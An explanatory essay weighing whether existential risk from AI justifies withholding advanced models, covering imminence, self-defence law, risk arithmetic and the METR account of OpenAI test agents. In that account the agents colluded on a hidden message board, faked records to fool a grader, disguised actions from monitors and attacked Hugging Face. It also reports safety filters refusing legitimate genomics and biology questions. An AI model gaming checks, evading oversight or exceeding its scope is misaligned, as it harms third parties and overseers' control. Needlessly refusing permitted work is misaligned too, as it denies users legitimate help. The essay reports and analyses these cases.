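# Are existential risks from AI imminent enough to justify withholding the benefits of advanced AI?

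## The argument and the terms it uses

The debate over withholding advanced AI concerns whether companies and governments should keep powerful AI systems from people who could use them, because such systems might one day threaten humanity's survival. By late 2026 developers were already holding some models back. On 28 September OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, delayed its GPT-6.1 Astra model after its researchers raised security concerns. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the version "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier. Its rival Anthropic had also delayed training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

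*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that many employees no longer believe the two companies can safely release the strongest models they have built. Some people would reserve those models for the companies' own use, and others would stop training new ones. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

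Critics answer that this caution harms the public. Some of the most concrete complaints come from working scientists. Patro (2026), in *Fable is not a useful model*, describes asking Anthropic's new public model, Claude Fable, to help rewrite a widely used genomics program in another programming language. The safety filter immediately rejected the request and offered an older model instead. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues more broadly that never building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would be worse than running a moderate risk to humanity's existence.

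In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls on the whole industry to slow down, but he also gives one of the strongest statements of what people could lose if AI is delayed. He writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years, and recalls that his own father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later.

### Terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An AI takeover that nobody could ever reverse would count as existential. In September 2026, Amodei worried that within 6–12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would not be existential by itself, because people could recover from it.

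Such a disaster could come from loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals their operators did not set and people can no longer stop or correct them. It could also come from misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm. A person can fear only one of these. The technology journalist Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, thinks that any AI strong enough to end humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it. He fears other humans with AI instead.

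A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was one in early 2023 but no longer is. Public release means making a model available to anyone who signs up or pays, as Anthropic did with Fable. Vetted access means that people or organisations can use the model only after someone has checked their identity and purpose. In July 2026, Claude Mythos, which Patro treats as the same model without Fable's extra caution, was open only to partners that Anthropic had approved.

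Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model, including for AI research, before or without public release. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. An open-weight model, such as the Chinese model Kimi K3, is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, so its developer can no longer control or recall it.

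### Three kinds of withholding

Withholding, in the broad sense, is any decision that keeps an AI capability from people who would otherwise have it. The word covers three different kinds of decision, and much of the disagreement comes from treating them as the same.

A developer can limit access to a model it has already deployed. It may admit only vetted users, as with Mythos, or admit everyone and block certain kinds of request, as with Fable. Some people can use the model's capabilities in both cases, but outsiders without credentials and legitimate users whose questions resemble dangerous ones lose access. How much they lose depends on the developer's restrictions, which change over time. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the blocks on biology questions to Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but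 still barred virology, toxicology and other work that could help an attacker as well as a doctor.

When a company keeps a model internal, its staff can still use it but the public can't, which gives the company an advantage. The public may get some of the benefit indirectly. An unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems. Mathematicians can now read and use those proofs, but OpenAI chose the problems. A company may also keep a model in-house for commercial reasons as well as for safety. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that a company with a narrow lead may earn more by building products with its best model than by selling access to competitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has disavowed that plan.

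Slowing development delays benefits that nobody has yet, so everyone goes without them for a time, including the developer and the patients they might have helped. Amodei proposes pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without halting it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he still calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Views differ widely on how much to slow down. Anthropic's first voluntary step is to wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it to help build better ones, a delay that Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds almost too small to discuss. Nvidia's chief executive, whose company sells the chips, wants no slowing at all. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*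 (2026) quotes him as saying "Run as fast as you can". Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports the criticism that a slowdown among the largest companies could entrench them just as smaller firms are trying to catch up.

A person can support slowing the development of AI without wanting to slow its release, or the reverse. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposes forbidding a company to use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. This would widen release and slow development. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist at City St George's, University of London, instead leans toward slowing deployment while the risks remain and continuing the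 research needed to understand them.

### Earlier rounds of the dispute

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. It then put out larger versions step by step, which it called staged release, so that people had time to assess each before the next. OpenAI acknowledged at the outset, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), that other researchers could reproduce the work. Two graduate students at Brown University did so that August, as *How to Share Dangerous AI* recounts, and OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model. When OpenAI published the full version in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but added that it could not be aware of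 every threat. In March 2023 the debate turned to development when the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter now has 31,810 signatures. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that systems already on the market could stay in use. Common Dreams reported that the inventor Ray Kurzweil did not sign, and that he pointed to "tremendous benefits" in medicine and other fields. Amodei now says that the idea of a pause "made little sense back then", because models were too weak for anyone to learn much about their dangers. The current run of restricted releases began in April 2026, and in June the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of another model.

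### The argument in numbered premises

The case against withholding, put together from its parts, runs as follows.

1. Existential threats from AI are not imminent.
2. Only an imminent threat justifies giving up large benefits.
3. Withholding powerful AI would cost research and medicine a great deal.
4. Restrictions on public access would not last anyway.

Therefore developers and governments should not withhold powerful AI.

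"Imminent" means, roughly, close enough in time that nobody can safely put off acting; the exact test is itself in dispute.

This argument is a composite. Critics tend to defend one or two of its premises without addressing the rest, and some would reject at least one. Franzen is calm because he doubts that a very powerful AI would want to exterminate people at all, a reason that doesn't depend on when such an AI arrives. wolajacy accepts that there is a moderate existential risk but would go ahead anyway. According to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, objects to restricted access because of the race with China.

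The list also combines two separate arguments. Premises 1 to 3 are about whether withholding is worth the benefits it gives up. If only an imminent threat can justify giving up large benefits, existential threats from AI are not imminent, and withholding gives up large benefits, then those threats do not justify withholding. This reasoning doesn't depend on whether the restrictions would hold, so it implies that a company would be wrong to lock a model away even if it could do so for fifty years.

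Premise 4 is about whether withholding works. If a capability will soon be everywhere, restricting it achieves nothing, however near the danger is and however small the sacrifice. People usually support this point with evidence about open-weight models. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a small test in which a molecular biologist asked several models about saponin, a soap-like plant compound that laboratories use to break open human cells in a patient's sample. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote reports that the biologist marked at 85%, compared with 75% for the older Claude Opus 5. The scores mean little because the test had only one question and one grader, but the refusal plainly did not keep the answer from anyone.

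Either argument can therefore hold even if the other fails. If researchers found good evidence that an AI takeover was six months away, Premise 1 would be false and the argument from cost would fail, but a critic could still say that restrictions are futile. If governments instead learned to enforce restrictions for decades, Premise 4 would be false, but the argument from cost would be just as strong.

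Both arguments have gaps. The argument from cost covers only existential threats, but its conclusion covers withholding for any reason. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had become more persistent and the company needed to balance that against unauthorised behaviour, which is a reason for delay even if extinction is a century away. A critic therefore has to add that no lesser danger justifies withholding. The argument from futility assumes that a restriction is worthless unless it lasts, but OpenAI held back GPT-2 to gain time for discussion even though it expected others to copy the model. A claim about public access also doesn't count against slower development unless one adds that competitors would continue at full speed.

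The two arguments also weaken each other, because the sooner a restriction fails, the less benefit it withholds. If a biologist can put the blocked question to an open-weight model the same afternoon, the restriction has delayed the research by only an afternoon. A critic can hold both claims by saying that restrictions constrain honest users while everyone else gets around them, but that further claim needs its own evidence.

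### The opposing argument

Defenders of withholding can answer in the same form.

1. Existential threats from AI are close, or may be closer than anyone can tell.
2. A threat need not be close to justify acting now, if it is grave enough and the defence takes long enough to prepare.
3. Withholding costs less than the catastrophe it guards against, because it mostly postpones benefits and does not destroy them.
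4. Restrictions that fail eventually still buy time.

Therefore developers and governments should withhold powerful AI until they have good grounds to think it safe.

Häggström compares the uncertainty about timing to driving in thick fog, knowing that the Grand Canyon is near but not where the edge is. The sensible thing is to stop the car before seeing the drop. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, calls the stakes of over-regulation "minuscule" beside those of under-regulation. She also thinks it unlikely that a society that stopped AI development would fail to restart it for an extremely long time. wolajacy takes nearly the opposite view, that investment drives the current pace, a pause would scare investors off, and restarting would be hard. This disagreement matters because the third premise fails if postponed benefits never arrive.

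There is a separate disagreement about how much extra time a restriction must provide. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that many years are necessary. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown.

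A critic needs only one of the two arguments, cost or futility, to succeed. A defender has to show both that withholding works and that it is worth the benefits it gives up. Either a close danger or a distant one that needs early preparation can make it worth them. But a defender can choose which measure to defend. Lifland, for example, can ask for a pause in building stronger models without wanting to take existing ones away from biologists, so a blocked question about saponin is not an objection to that pause.

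## What makes a threat imminent, and whether that is the right test

Premise 2 of the case against withholding is that only an imminent threat justifies giving up large benefits. People mean at least three things by "imminent", and a threat can be imminent in one sense but not in the others.

### Three meanings

The most common meaning is that the harm is close in time. The blogger Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, has this in mind when he argues that AI could not realistically wipe out humanity before late 2029 at the earliest. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker promises that his views are independent of it.)

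"Imminent" can also mean that the harm has a substantial chance of happening in any given year. A town on a flood plain with a one in ten chance of flooding each year is in danger now, even though nobody knows whether the river will burst its banks this spring or in twelve years.

Finally, it can mean that the last chance to prevent the harm is near, however far off the harm itself is. This depends on lead time, the time needed to prepare a defence. Suppose a catastrophe becomes possible in five years and safeguards against it take four years to build. Work then has to start within one year, even though the probability of the catastrophe is zero in each of the next five. If people wait until the danger is two years off, when everybody would agree that it is close, the safeguards will be ready two years late.

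A threat can also be close and nearly certain without requiring immediate action. If a hurricane is almost certain to hit in three days, a homeowner who needs one afternoon to board up the windows can safely wait until tomorrow.

Lead time depends on the defence as well as the threat. A developer can quickly add a filter to a model that runs on its own servers, or limit access to vetted users. An international slowdown of the kind Lifland wants might take years to negotiate. So a person could reasonably think it's too early to restrict biologists' access and already late to start talking to China. But the last chance to restrict an open-weight model comes just before its developer publishes it.

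### The self-defence analogy

The idea that a threat must be imminent before anyone may act on it is clearest in the law of self-defence. In December 1837, during a rebellion in the British colony of Upper Canada, a force from the Canadian side crossed the border and attacked the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that had been helping to supply the rebels. The raiders set the ship on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls. Britain called this self-defence. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, answered that the necessity of self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers still usually begin with those words when they ask whether a state may strike first.

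Webster's adjectives describe the necessity of defence, as the international lawyer O'Meara (2022) points out in *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against 'imminent' armed attacks*. A defence can be necessary now even if the attack is some way off. It is easy to read Webster as saying that the attack itself must be instant, as the UK's Attorney General did in 2017.

Other readers find a separate requirement of imminence in the formula. *The Merits of the Case*, a book chapter on the *Caroline* dispute, cites a historian who splits it into necessity ("leaving no choice of means"), proportionality, and imminence ("no moment for deliberation"). Even on this reading, "no moment for deliberation" describes how long the defender has left to decide, which is closer to a test of whether this is the last chance to act than a test of how soon the attack will come.

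The UK, the United States and Australia have since explicitly broadened the test by adopting a list of factors from the British lawyer Daniel Bethlehem for judging whether an armed attack is imminent. The list includes how immediate the threat is, how probable the attack is, how much damage it would do, and whether there will be other opportunities to stop it effectively. It covers all three meanings of "imminent". O'Meara argues that imminence, understood this way, stands in for necessity, meaning that a state may act early if an effective defence requires it. The list is controversial, and O'Meara doubts that it reflects current international law.

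Many philosophers reach a similar view by thinking about individuals. In a standard example, a kidnapper intends to kill a prisoner in a week, and the prisoner's only chance to fight back comes today. It would be absurd to insist that the prisoner wait until the kidnapper raises the knife. The prisoner may act now because acting now is necessary. On this view, imminence is only evidence of necessity, since a person whose attacker is seconds away usually has no other option. The legal philosopher Kimberly Ferzan disagrees. She holds that imminence matters apart from necessity, because it marks the point at which someone has actually become an aggressor and isn't merely a person who might attack later.

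Critics of withholding can find some support in the law on the use of force. O'Meara accepts early action only when force is the sole reasonable choice left and the state has positively identified a future attack. States may not use force against a latent threat, however grave it is. In 2002 the United States claimed a right to act even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain, and most other states rejected the idea. AI takeover looks a lot like a latent threat, because nobody can name the system that would do it or say when it would happen.

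But the rule is strict because a state that strikes first may kill people who had planned nothing, and because powerful states would abuse a looser rule. A company that withholds a model doesn't attack anyone, though it may still do serious harm, for instance by delaying a cure. People routinely accept burdens to guard against harms that are neither near nor identified, as when cities require sprinklers in buildings with no sign of fire. Ferzan's point also matters little here, because a company doesn't have to show that a biologist is an aggressor before declining to sell them a product.

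So the self-defence analogy doesn't support Premise 2 if the premise means that the harm must be close in time, which is the reading critics usually need. It better supports a weaker principle, that a precaution should have stronger evidence behind it the more it burdens other people.

### Converting a forecast into a yearly rate

Forecasts about AI usually give a probability over some period, which makes it hard to tell whether the threat is imminent. For example, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Other specialists give very different numbers.

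Suppose the risk is the same every year, and call it *r*. Humanity gets through one year with probability 1 − *r*, and through ten years with probability (1 − *r*)^10. A 10% risk over the decade means that

(1 − *r*)^10 = 0.9, so *r* = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105.

That is about 1.05% a year, or 1 in 95. It is slightly more than 1% because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived the years before. At that rate, the risk over three years is about 3.1%.

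If "imminent" means that the harm will probably happen soon, the existential threat from AI is not imminent. The chance of a catastrophe in the next three years is about 3%.

If "imminent" means that the harm is likely in any given year, then whether AI risk is imminent depends on how high the probability must be, and that threshold should depend on what is at stake. A 1-in-95 chance of rain is no reason to cancel a picnic, but no airline would fly a plane with a 1-in-95 chance of crashing that year.

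If "imminent" means that the last chance to act is near, we need to know how long safeguards take to build as well as the yearly risk. If they take four years, people who start today still run a risk of about 4.1% before the safeguards are ready. Each year of delay adds roughly one percentage point. At a constant yearly rate, the risk therefore grows steadily with delay, and there is no final deadline for starting.

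The constant rate is an assumption, and probably a poor one for a technology that is changing so fast. Decker could be right that there is no realistic danger for three years, and Hubinger could still be right about the decade. If the decade's 10% risk all fell in its last seven years, it would come to about 1.5% a year. If safeguards take four years to build, work on them had to start a year ago to finish before that risk begins. This is a problem for Premise 2, because showing that no catastrophe is close doesn't show that it's safe to wait.

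The figure of 1.05% is one researcher's judgement expressed as a number, and the decimal places don't make it more reliable. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, quote the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pointed out that there are actuarial statistics for asteroid strikes but none for an AI catastrophe.

### The case for acting early

The main reason to act before a threat is close is that extinction is permanent, while a company that holds back a model this year can still release it next year.

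The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends a careful version of this idea, a precautionary principle limited to catastrophes. He argues that if the worst case is bad enough, special measures can be worthwhile even when nobody can reliably estimate its probability. He rejects the broader principle that society should guard against every possible harm, even an unproven one, because precautions carry risks of their own. He also thinks it makes sense to give something up to keep options open when a harm would be irreversible. How much to give up depends on how much harm the precaution itself would do, so the principle alone isn't enough to decide whether a company should delay a model that could help cure a disease.

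People also disagree about whether a precaution can be undone. KatjaGrace compares those who fear that a pause would become permanent to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again. wolajacy, who worries about investors leaving, expects an "AI winter" in which only Moore's law (the long-run improvement in computer chips) would drive AI forward. On that account, progress would continue, but much more slowly. A slow restart is a loss, and a permanent one for anyone who dies before it, but it is different from humanity never building advanced AI.

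Some pauses would be easier to reverse than others. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that one leading company stop its frontier training runs, move the staff to safety research and products, and resume training if the pause doesn't lead others to pause. The company would lose some ground to its competitors during the pause.

Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. In a TIME essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He doesn't claim precision. He chose the number because several of the most basic debates about AI safety remain open, and he expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course. If so, waiting for an answer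 is in effect a decision to carry on. He concludes that the time to pause is now.

Irving's 50% shouldn't also be converted into a yearly rate, because he gives no date by which people would die. He thinks that what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. This is a claim about when the last chance to change the outcome will be, so it could be true even if nobody dies in the next three years.

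Irving's argument has a gap. If the big questions will stay open, one of them may be whether a pause makes things better or worse, and uncertainty alone doesn't favour pausing over continuing. To justify a pause, he needs the asymmetry between delay and extinction, and the pause has to be a good use of the time. He also needs to be right that the evidence will come too late, which is itself a forecast.

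The case for acting early also has a more modest version. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told an audience in Toronto that a catastrophe is plausible enough to prepare for, whether its probability is 5%, 50% or 90%. Henry adds that the odds should affect how much society spends, but not which direction it takes. This is persuasive for his own subject, research into what AI models are computing internally, because such research is useful whether the danger turns out to be large or small. It is much less persuasive for withholding advanced AI, because a person who thinks the odds are 5% might gladly pay for the research but refuse to give up a new cancer drug.

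Many people who think the danger is distant don't accept Premise 2. Decker opposes a pause by the leading companies alone, since their competitors would catch up and take bigger risks. But he wants those companies to spend more on monitoring and to delay whenever a risky situation comes up. Jecker and colleagues quote a 2008 passage in which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković wrote that AI was "not an ongoing or imminent global catastrophic risk", but Bostrom and Ćirković went on to call it one of the main challenges to humanity's future, arguably the main one.

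### The case for waiting

The best reason to delay a pause is that people will know more later, which is why Amodei thinks the 2023 call for one came too soon. Six months spent studying GPT-4 would have used up political goodwill and might have taught researchers little about the agents of 2026.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues go further in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, arguing that the world would get a warning. They wrote after the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement, in which leading researchers called for the world to treat extinction from AI as a global priority. They argue that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and raw materials, so a superintelligent system would presumably want to keep people alive. It might find them superfluous only if machines ran the whole economy by themselves, from the mines and shipping to the chip factories and power plants.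 Building such an economy would take a long time, and each major step would be a "checkpoint" where people could notice the danger and intervene, as would an attempt to give AI control of weapons of mass destruction.

Checkpoints such as robots in the mines would be a good reason to wait if they gave warning earlier than the lead time for safeguards, and if the dangerous path had to go through them. If safeguards take four years, a checkpoint that people pass two years before the danger is not much use. Decker, who is no alarmist, thinks the likeliest route to extinction is an AI that behaves like a cancer, escaping the systems that monitor it for long enough to use biological weapons or to convince governments that they are under nuclear attack. That route doesn't require robots in the mines, because such an AI could kill people even if it needed them to survive.

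People would also have to act on the warning. Irving observes that companies don't tend to act on ambiguous evidence that takes game theory to interpret. He is talking about promises to pause if others pause, but a plan to stop at the first clear sign of danger has the same problem if the signs are ambiguous.

Another reason to wait is that early measures can be aimed at the wrong problem. Richards and colleagues argue that unknowns multiply so quickly with time that planning around distant forecasts becomes impractical. OpenAI was cautious about GPT-2 because of deceptive and abusive text. Seven years later it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was so persistent, a problem that nobody could have studied properly in GPT-2. Still, some preparations are useful against many different dangers. A company that learns how to contain a model, or a government that learns how to test one, can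 use that skill again when new dangers appear.

Richards and colleagues also compare the demand for early action to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal damnation outweighs everything else. If an outcome is infinitely bad, any probability above zero makes it the top priority, which would justify almost anything, including bombing data centres. This is a fair objection to people who rely on infinite stakes, but not to someone who thinks the risk is 1% a year, because a risk that size would matter even if the stakes were enormous but finite. So the objection works only if extinction is very unlikely, which is a dispute about Premise 1.

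False alarms also do harm. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse when it finally published GPT-2 in full, and an outcome like that gives people a reason to dismiss the next warning. This isn't entirely fair, because a quiet year after a precaution may mean that the precaution worked or that there was never any danger, and it is often impossible to tell which.

The problem is worse for low-probability forecasts. Even if a forecast of a 10% risk over ten years is correct, there is a 90% chance that the decade will end without a catastrophe, and many people will then say the forecasters were wrong. Researchers who want to be believed in year nine therefore have a reason to state their odds plainly now and save their most burdensome demands for when the evidence is better. This is a reason to be careful about how they warn and how much they ask for, more than a reason to do nothing.

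### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Jecker and her colleagues open their paper in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* with a Buddhist tale in which a fruit falls on a hare, who decides that the earth is ending. The other animals join in the panic and nearly stampede into the sea. The paper argues that talk of extinction takes attention away from harms that AI is already doing, which worries Jecker and her colleagues more than lost credibility. Their examples include a preliminary study in which GPT-4 gave different diagnoses depending on a patient's race or gender, and a lawyer fined for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. They also see a conflict of interest when technology companies, which profit from AI, lead the public debate about its ethics.

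They also argue that it would be inconsistent to halt AI because of an existential risk while doing little about nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant infections, which they think are plausibly at least as likely to threaten humanity. The inconsistency seems real, but doing more about the other risks would resolve it just as well as doing less about AI risk.

One reply to the argument from distraction is that society can deal with both kinds of harm. Jecker and colleagues largely agree, since they conclude that people should take existential risk seriously alongside other urgent concerns. They do not measure how much attention extinction has taken from anything else, and one survey they cite suggests that near-term harms kept scientists' attention. *Nature* polled 1,600 scientists in 2023, the year of the pause letter and the extinction statement, and most of them reported worries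 about near-term problems such as bias and fraud in research.

Richards and colleagues raise a tougher objection to "do both". Governments pass only so many laws each year, academics can study only so many risks, and people tend to worry about whatever those around them worry about. More seriously, the same rule can reduce one danger and increase another. Their example is a limit on publishing models openly, which might prevent an AI beyond human control but could also make AI systems less transparent and strengthen monopolies.

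How serious this is depends on the kind of withholding. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because of unauthorised behaviour, which is a nuisance to customers today and is also what people who fear a takeover want fixed, so both concerns supported the delay. With open weights, the two concerns can conflict directly, because a rule that stops a dangerous model from spreading also stops independent researchers from downloading it to check whether it treats patients differently by race.

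## How close loss of human control over AI is

Premise 1 of the case against withholding is that existential threats from AI are not imminent. This is harder to claim about loss of control than it was a year ago, because in July 2026 about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of the test and attacked another company.

For an AI system to endanger humanity by escaping human control, four conditions would have to hold at once. The system would need the capability to do damage on that scale, a tendency to act against its instructions, and an opportunity to do so, such as access to computers that its operator doesn't monitor. People would also have to fail to stop it. Each condition is harder to meet than it would be for an ordinary accident. For example, a company might lose control of its agents for a weekend, but an existential catastrophe would require people to fail to stop them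 permanently.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where much of the AI field stores and shares its models and datasets. In early July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can break into software through known weaknesses. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that OpenAI described as highly persistent.

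METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a detailed outside account of what happened next. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI's offices for six days in total. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and could redact what they published.

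OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. While doing so, they noticed one another. One wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". About 1,200 agents ended up on this improvised board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days.

Eventually, most of the messages were about cheating. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they expected the automated grader to read the record of their work and disqualify any answer they hadn't reached legitimately. So they tried to fake the records, swap the tasks for easier ones and find out how the grader worked. One agent acted as a manager and handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others recruited agents that had little of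 their budget left, talking them into experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' scores but give the group information.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. The agents hoped to find records of other runs of the test there that contained clues about the grader. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. METR found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. They joined anyway because they expected the cheating research to be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

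METR believes OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents were worried about, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had and left Hugging Face alone.

Amodei takes the incident very seriously but says that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. The public never had access to the model mainly responsible. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as a research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

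### Why observers disagree about the incident

Amodei cites the attack as one of his two reasons why the industry must slow down. He thinks an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have caused a catastrophe. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

The same facts can also be read as a serious security failure at one company, no more a step towards human extinction than any other large hack. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to take over anything. In the cases METR examined, when agents reasoned about faking their records, they were trying to fool the automated grader, not people. The causes included impossible tasks, poor isolation and an unusually persistent prototype, and OpenAI can fix all of those.

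This is less reassuring because the agents used stolen access, faked records, sacrificed members of their own group and attacked an unrelated company, all for a test score. Nobody had to give them a desire for power. An agent that pursues almost any goal hard enough has a reason to do the same things when people are in the way.

Knowing whether the agents would have gone further would do most to settle the matter, but that question was outside METR's remit, as was how training produced the behaviour. METR's researchers also couldn't run the main model themselves to find out. The incident therefore shows that agents will break rules they understand in order to score well, but not how far they would go.

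### What the incident means for the four conditions

The tendency of AI agents to act against instructions isn't confined to OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic had reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat. Amodei says the incidents at other companies were less severe. Nobody can work out a rate of misbehaviour from the July numbers, though. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents joined the message board, but agents that never found it had no chance to join.

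Opportunities for agents to escape human control are common. AI companies run agents in huge numbers and connect them to tools, networks and one another, because that makes them useful. The July agents reached the outside world without being publicly released.

The evidence that humans failed to stop the agents is mixed. OpenAI has said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards during training as early as May. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July and slowed on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended, including those of every central coordinator METR had identified. METR doesn't know why so many ended at once. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, but agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after that.

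This means that people noticed late and were slow to regain control, and that the agents depended on computers that other people owned. Each agent's part in the attack ended when its run did. A system that threatened humanity would have to keep running after its operator tried to shut it down, despite opposition from governments and every other company with something to lose.

Stopping a system also requires knowing what it is doing. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained actions the agents had disguised. The disguised actions METR noticed were small tests, but it couldn't rule out having missed better-hidden ones. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to use other AI agents to read much of them, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

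The July agents clearly did not meet the capability condition. Breaking into one company's servers requires far less capability than gaining permanent power over humanity. So for this threat, Premise 1 depends mostly on how fast capability is growing.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Amodei believes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. If it goes far enough, a company could move from agents that embarrass it to agents it can't stop, and do so before anyone has built better controls.

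Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tried to measure one part of this by testing how well a model, given a research problem, chooses experiments and draws conclusions from them. The model described each experiment in words, and the same second AI always wrote the code and reported the results, so a model couldn't win just by being a better programmer. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip companies use to train AI. Jaffe and Sherburn gave the same eight problems to 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

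The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts. If an expert needed the full 40 hours to reach a score, a model with that advantage would need about 17. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, and Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than the figure for any one model. Efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. At the recent rate, it would grow sixteenfold in a year.

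They also measured the quality of the final results, regardless of how long a model took. This quality has doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, growing about 1.8-fold a year, with no sign of acceleration. The two trends are compatible if returns diminish. Late in an attempt, an expert may spend many hours on small improvements, so a slightly better researcher can reach the same score much sooner without ending up far ahead. People who expect an explosion in AI capability will tend to quote the efficiency figure, though skeptics can cite the quality figure.

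Which of them matters more depends on what is limiting AI research. If companies are short of chips for experiments, doubling a researcher's efficiency is as good as doubling the chips. If they are short of ideas, the added efficiency is worth less. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model check 540 of the models' final entries for originality, and it found none with a truly new component. The human experts' entries had none either, so this may reflect the limits of what anyone can do in 40 hours on one chip.

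A bigger limitation is that all eight problems came with quick, clean scores, which real frontier research seldom has. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from two models on four of the problems, the models' efficiency fell by roughly half, although with so few problems the drop wasn't statistically significant. The test also didn't require models to choose which problems are worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this result a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

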